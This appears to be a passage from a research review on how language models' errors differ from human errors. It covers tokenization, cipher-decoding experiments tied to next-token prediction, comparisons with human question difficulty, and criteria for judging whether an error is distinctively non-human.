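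People can also understand words without being able to break them into parts. José Morais and colleagues (1979) asked adults in Portugal to delete or add a sound at the beginning of a spoken word or an invented one, as in turning "purso" into "urso". Those who had never learned to read found this very hard, while people from similar backgrounds who had learned to read as adults usually managed it. The illiterate adults spoke and understood Portuguese, but they had never learned to treat a word as a row of separate sounds. Nobody would conclude from this that they had a different kind of mind. Similarly, we can infer little about whether a model understands the word "strawberry" from its failure to count the r's.

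The parallel isn't exact. The illiterate adults heard the sounds and could tell apart words that differ in a single sound, but they couldn't deliberately access those sounds. When a word is a single token, the model doesn't receive its letters and can only use what it has learned about them elsewhere.

A model's errors in reading text can also be compared to perceptual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to have different lengths because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after you measure them, but you can reason about length and get the right answer with a ruler. Spelling out a word helps a model in a similar way. If the error disappears when the model gets the same information in another form, the fault is probably in perception. By this test, most glitch-token failures come from the input, whereas miscounted letters have at least two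 causes.

Defenders of the alien interpretation can point out that a person who can't read a smudged word normally notices and says so, while GPT-4 wrote "jndl" as if nothing were wrong. But human perception can also fill gaps without warning. When a cough replaces a speech sound in a recorded sentence, listeners typically hear the missing sound and can't say exactly where the cough occurred. The sound they fill in fits the sentence, though. GPT-5's "people" is at least related to the right word, but "jndl" makes no sense in any context.

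A bad input doesn't fully explain this confident substitution, and researchers could test it directly. They could ask a model to copy glitch tokens, normal tokens and equally rare strings made of several normal tokens, and to rate its confidence in each copy. People would do the same with words blurred to different degrees. If the model's confidence fell when it misread a string, as people's presumably would, its response to bad input would look fairly human-like. If it stayed just as confident, the model would differ from people in how it monitors its own reading, as well as in its use of a tokenizer.

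### Checking the stimuli in other experiments

Experimenters use invented words, scrambled alphabets and rows of symbols to keep a model from answering from memory, but these are also the stimuli that a tokenizer is most likely to split in unexpected ways. If one condition uses common words and another uses symbols, the conditions may differ in how well the model can read them, as well as in what the experimenter meant to vary.

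This is easy to check. The experimenter can run every stimulus through the model's own tokenizer, match token counts across conditions, and ask the model in a separate prompt to copy each item. The experimenter should drop any item the model can't copy. For tasks that depend on single letters or digits, running a version with spaces between the characters also helps. If the model succeeds only on the spaced version, the original task measured how the model reads text more than how it reasons.

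## Tracing a non-human error to its cause

Equally strange errors can have different causes, as with glitch tokens and the reversal curse, so a researcher has to find out what produces an error before treating it as evidence about how a model thinks.

### Candidate causes and how to isolate them

The researcher first repeats the item several times to check whether the error came from random sampling, then changes one suspected cause while keeping everything else the same.

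| Suspected cause | Intervention | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | Give the same text in another encoding, for example with spaces between the letters | The error disappears |
| Misunderstood instructions | Teach the task with examples and feedback, and have the model write down each step | The error disappears, or the steps belong to a different task |
| Training frequency | Compare common and rare versions of equally difficult tasks | Accuracy follows frequency |
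| Post-training | Compare the base model with its post-trained versions | Only one of them makes the error |
| Size | Compare different sizes of one model family | The error shrinks or grows with size |
| Training objective | Train two otherwise identical models to predict different things | Only one of them makes the error |

The first three interventions need only new prompts, the next two need access to several versions of a model, and the last needs new training runs. It makes sense to start with the prompts, because a badly encoded word or a misread instruction can look like a deeper fault. An error can also have more than one cause, as Llama's miscounted letters did.

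Post-training can add errors as well as remove them. Hou and colleagues cite work showing that instruction tuning can strengthen human-like decision biases.

Researchers can repeat the test on current models to find out whether language models in general make the error or only an older generation does. They can also test people under the same restriction as the model to find out whether the error is non-human. For example, if the model had to answer immediately without writing anything down, the people should have to do the same.

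### Predicting errors from the training task

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) worked in the opposite direction, from a cause to the errors it should produce. They asked what problem training forces a model to solve, which is next-token prediction (also called autoregression), and what side effects the solution should have when people use the model for other tasks. They compared these side effects to human back pain, which some biologists attribute to walking upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs.

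Their argument uses Bayes' rule. A model looks for the most probable output given an input, and

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first term on the right measures how well an output fits the input. The second measures how probable the output is as text, regardless of the input. In a cipher-decoding task, only one message fits, so the first term should be zero for every other message and the second should make no difference. But neural networks rarely estimate a probability as exactly zero, so common text still has an advantage.

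In one test, the correct message was that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". To use invented numbers, if the model's estimate of the first term were 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.01 for "changed", and "changed" were 1,000 times as probable in such a sentence, the odds would favor "changed" by about 11 to 1.

McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this. Models should do better when the right answer is probable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. They should also do better on tasks that are common in the training text, because practice makes their estimates of the first term more accurate. The probability of the input should matter less, because models can often handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones.

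### Ciphers, word lists and counting

They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks, mostly ones with a simple procedure that works equally well for any input. The probable sentences came from news stories. To make improbable ones, the researchers replaced some words with unlikely alternatives and then shuffled the order. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| What varied | Task | Accuracy, probable or common | Accuracy, improbable or rare |
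|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decoding ROT13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Input | Encoding into ROT13 | 21% | 11% |
| Task | Translating into a common or a rare version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4 failed on most of the 25 possible shifts, including ROT12. It scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large sample of web text, and below 3% on the rest. Its wrong answers on rare shifts were often well-known sayings or quotations. For example, it decoded one ROT10 message as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts but still scored highest on 13.

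When models counted the words in lists of up to 100, their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which appear more often in text than neighbouring numbers. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common a number is than with how large it is (0.84 and 0.70, ignoring the sign). A model that guesses round numbers when it is unsure will be right more often when the true number is round, so the jumps don't show that GPT-4 is better at counting 30 words than 29.

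### Which causes these experiments isolate

Input format does not explain the results well, because the models passed a test of whether they knew how their tokens are spelled, and two of the tasks in the table only move whole words around. Misunderstood instructions are also unlikely to be the main cause, because both effects remained when the prompt included several solved examples. The larger model, GPT-4, generally did much better than GPT-3.5, but its errors still depended on probability.

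The cipher results are weaker evidence about task frequency than they seem. The alphabet has 26 letters, so in ROT13, shifting forwards or backwards gives the same letter. A model that confuses encoding with decoding will therefore still get ROT13 right, but get ROT12 wrong. This can't explain GPT-4's success with shifts of 1 and 3, where direction matters, but it may account for part of the peak at 13 in other models.

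Some of the other pairs are also unequal, because people too might find it harder to sort words into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order, or to make an acronym from second letters than from first letters. The best-matched pair is probably the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula, which multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32, and a formula that multiplies by 7/5 and adds 31. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all did significantly worse on the second. A stronger test would train small models on text in which the researcher controls how often each task appears.

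The experiments did not vary the training objective or compare base models with post-trained ones. McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models text would probably favour likely outputs, and that any system that learns from statistics would probably do better on common tasks. Their results therefore support an explanation based on learning the statistics of text, but they can't show that predicting the next token is responsible, rather than another objective such as filling in gaps.

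### What reasoning changes

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, provided a partial test of post-training. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version some of the same tasks. It did much better than the earlier models on many of them, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning but reports its length, which tended to be greater when the answer was improbable.

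Task frequency had a clear effect on o1's accuracy only after the researchers made two of the tasks harder. Before that, its scores were so high that they could have hidden a difference. On acronyms, for example, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the words into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. It also decoded ROT13 better than ROT12 when the messages were improbable. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 used far more reasoning on second-letter acronyms and ROT12 than on the common versions, although three other pairs of tasks showed almost no such difference.

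Training for reasoning therefore seems to weaken the influence of probability without removing it. But o1 may differ from the earlier models in many other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this training.

No one seems to have published a repeat of these experiments on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Such models may well score close to 100% on the original items, so a repeat would need harder ones. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) offers a suitable design for ciphers, which combines different shifts with both real and nonsense words. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan have models count repeated symbols until they fail, which avoids perfect scores.

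A newer cipher study, *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026), tested three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families instead. It gave them random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced each one. The method treats the log-probability a model gives each answer as the sum of a fixed preference, the evidence in the prompt and some noise. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, so averaging over many of them reveals the preference.

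All three models clearly preferred some shifts to others, but the pattern differed from model to model. If the frequency of ciphers on the web were the only cause, models trained largely on web text should have similar preferences. Something else, such as the choice of training data or post-training, probably contributes too.

### Errors on questions people find easy

Probability is one reason a task that is easy for a person can be hard for a model. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) studied this mismatch more generally by comparing how hard questions are for people with the errors of several model families. Questions that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too. But users could not trust every answer to even the easiest questions, including answers from the larger models with more post-training.

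This finding is easy to overstate. Zhou and colleagues didn't find that the order of difficulty had reversed, but a summary by Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher who commented on the paper for Science Media Centre Spain, makes it sound as if they had. He described the finding as larger models becoming less reliable on simpler questions. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models, but anecdotes can't show how common the failures are.

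*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) provides better evidence about newer models. It uses 339 mathematics questions from Korea's college entrance exam, along with the error rates of hundreds of thousands of test-takers. With a large reasoning budget, Gemini 3 Pro answered 99.4% correctly, GPT-5.1 93.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 87.6%. Gemini's score amounts to about two wrong answers, so at least one model comes close, on this exam, to the reliability that Zhou and colleagues found missing. The questions are public, so the models may have seen them in training, but they did no worse on the one exam held after GPT-5's training data ended.

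Park and colleagues also calculated how steeply each model's error rate rises with people's across questions. A slope of 1 means that when people's error rate is 10 points higher on one question than another, the model's is too. Reasoning raised the slope of a small Qwen model from 0.44 to 0.88, so its errors became more human-like. The strongest models had slopes below 0.4 when they reasoned, but a model that makes almost no errors must have a slope near zero, so these low slopes don't show that different questions were hard for them than for people.

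They also report that reasoning sometimes spoils a correct answer. Of the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of people got wrong, a larger Qwen model answered 11 correctly without reasoning and incorrectly with it. That is only 5% of the 204, but the model got just 6.5% of the whole set right without reasoning, or about 22 questions, so it may have lost about half of its correct answers. Some of the 11 could have been lucky guesses, in which case reasoning did not spoil them.

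To compare models with similar accuracy, Park and colleagues measured whether reasoning helped more on questions that people find hard or on those they find easy. Two such models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored +24.3 and −4.0 respectively. The scores show where a model improved, but not which errors remain. If a model answered everything correctly with reasoning, its score would depend entirely on its errors without reasoning.

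The length of a model's reasoning is more closely related to how hard people find a question than the model's errors are. In Park and colleagues' data, reasoning models wrote about 100 more tokens for each percentage point increase in people who got a question wrong. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that, as models reason more, the length of their reasoning increasingly follows human difficulty rather than their own likelihood of failing. A researcher who uses length as a stand-in for human response time could therefore find a good match even when the model and people get different questions wrong.

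Other tasks still produce clear mismatches. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used word puzzles with spelling restrictions. When "loll" was a solution, people found it 83% of the time and models found it 2% of the time. Models also found "data" and "papa" less than 8% of the time, even though both words are clearly in their vocabulary. All three words repeat letters and the puzzles depend on spelling, so the input format would be the first thing to check.

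The mismatch that Zhou and colleagues described has therefore nearly disappeared for the best model on one mathematics exam, but not in general. Asking a model which questions people will find hard does not reliably solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' estimates of difficulty agreed more with each other than with real students' results, and GPT-5's estimates (correlation of 0.34) were worse than those of the older GPT-4.1 (0.44).

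### Changing details that should not matter

When an irrelevant change to a question alters a model's answer, critics often take this as a sign that the model isn't really reasoning. This argument assumes that people would not be affected. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested the assumption by giving the same everyday problems to 142 people and 46 models. In one problem, something is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant chooses whether the thing gets warmer or colder. The correct answer is colder, because the thing isn't on the stove. When the thing was coffee, 79% of people chose correctly, but when it was stew, fewer than 1% did.

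People answered 71% of the questions correctly. A second group tended to repeat its mistakes when asked the same questions again, so carelessness doesn't explain most of the errors. The models had trouble with many of the same problems. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma 4 12B preferred the right answer. For changes of a single object, such as coffee to stew, the correlation was 0.40. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than people, at 90% and 87%, but their errors matched people's less closely.

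Some of the human "errors" may be reasonable interpretations. A reader told that Ali turns on the stove may assume this matters to the story and that somebody is about to heat the stew. That would make people's answers less irrational, but not explain why the same details influence models.

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the cause inside the models by studying attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention in each layer. For each problem, they wrote three versions with a relevant change, such as "north" to "south", and three with an irrelevant change, such as "painting" to "mountain". They ran the original problem but replaced one head's output with the output it had produced on a changed version. They classed the head as sensitive to content if the irrelevant change moved the model's answer more, and as sensitive to abstract structure if the relevant change did.

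Switching off the most content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the match with human accuracy. Switching off the most abstract heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random. This is good evidence that responses to content produce much of the human-like pattern in these models. However, removing the content-sensitive heads also did more harm to the models' accuracy, so general damage may explain part of the loss. The results are only indirect evidence about people, since nobody can switch off the corresponding parts of a human mind.

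The result concerns changes of content, and people may not share a model's sensitivity to other changes. For example, an accidental double space altered GPT-3.5's answer about Sam's popcorn, an effect with no obvious human counterpart. A researcher who reports that "rewording" affects a model should therefore specify what changed.

### Whether frequency shapes people in the same way

A similar objection applies to the cipher experiments. People also do better on tasks they have practised and read probable sentences more easily. They can even make mistakes when a simple rule gives the answer. Studdiford and Lupyan cite earlier work by Lupyan in which people who could state the rule for even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number. A familiarity effect alone therefore doesn't show that a model is alien.

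McCoy and colleagues reply that the effect is probably smaller in people and appears in different situations. A person who has learned to decode ROT13 can count 12 letters instead of 13, so changing the shift should hardly affect their accuracy, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from at least 50% to below 3% with that change. Familiarity should also affect people mainly when they answer quickly or from memory, and much less when they follow a written procedure. But o1 did far better on probable messages even though it wrote out its reasoning.

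This reply is plausible, but McCoy and colleagues did not test any people. Researchers could have people and models decode the same short messages, once answering immediately and once with room for notes, and compare how much accuracy each group loses on improbable messages. People in a hurry might also write "changed" for "chanted". If they still did so after working through every letter on paper, the case for a non-human error would be much weaker.

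### Criteria for a diagnostic signature

An error is a diagnostic signature if it helps to distinguish a non-human process from a human-like one. It should meet four criteria:

- **It survives a change of input format.** Most glitch-token failures don't, because replacing the token repairs them.
- **People do not show it under matched conditions.** Sensitivity to irrelevant content fails here, at least for the everyday problems that Studdiford and Lupyan used.
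- **It recurs across model families.** Otherwise it may reflect one developer's choices. Hou and colleagues found that 19 of 23 families gave more false alarms than people to ordinary letters in the 2-back task, and leaving out any one family barely changed the average excess.
- **It predicts new errors.** An explanation that someone invents after seeing an error can fit almost anything, so it should also predict which untested items the model will get wrong, and preferably which wrong answers it will give.

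The third criterion excludes some striking failures. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common-sense traps like the one in its title, where walking doesn't work because the car has to be there too. The five pairs of models with the least similar failures all included Claude Opus 4.7. The traps that catch one model may therefore be poor predictors of which traps catch another.

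The table applies the criteria to the two effects that researchers have studied most closely here.

| Criterion | Lower accuracy when the right answer is improbable text | Sensitivity to irrelevant content in everyday problems |
|---|---|---|
| Survives a change of input format | Probably, since it also appears in tasks that only move whole words | Not tested directly |
| Absent in people under matched conditions | Unknown | No, people show it too |
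| Recurs across model families | Yes, in models from four developers | Yes, broadly across 46 models |
| Predicts new errors | Yes, including the tendency to replace an unlikely word with a likely one | Yes, it reappeared in a new set of problems |
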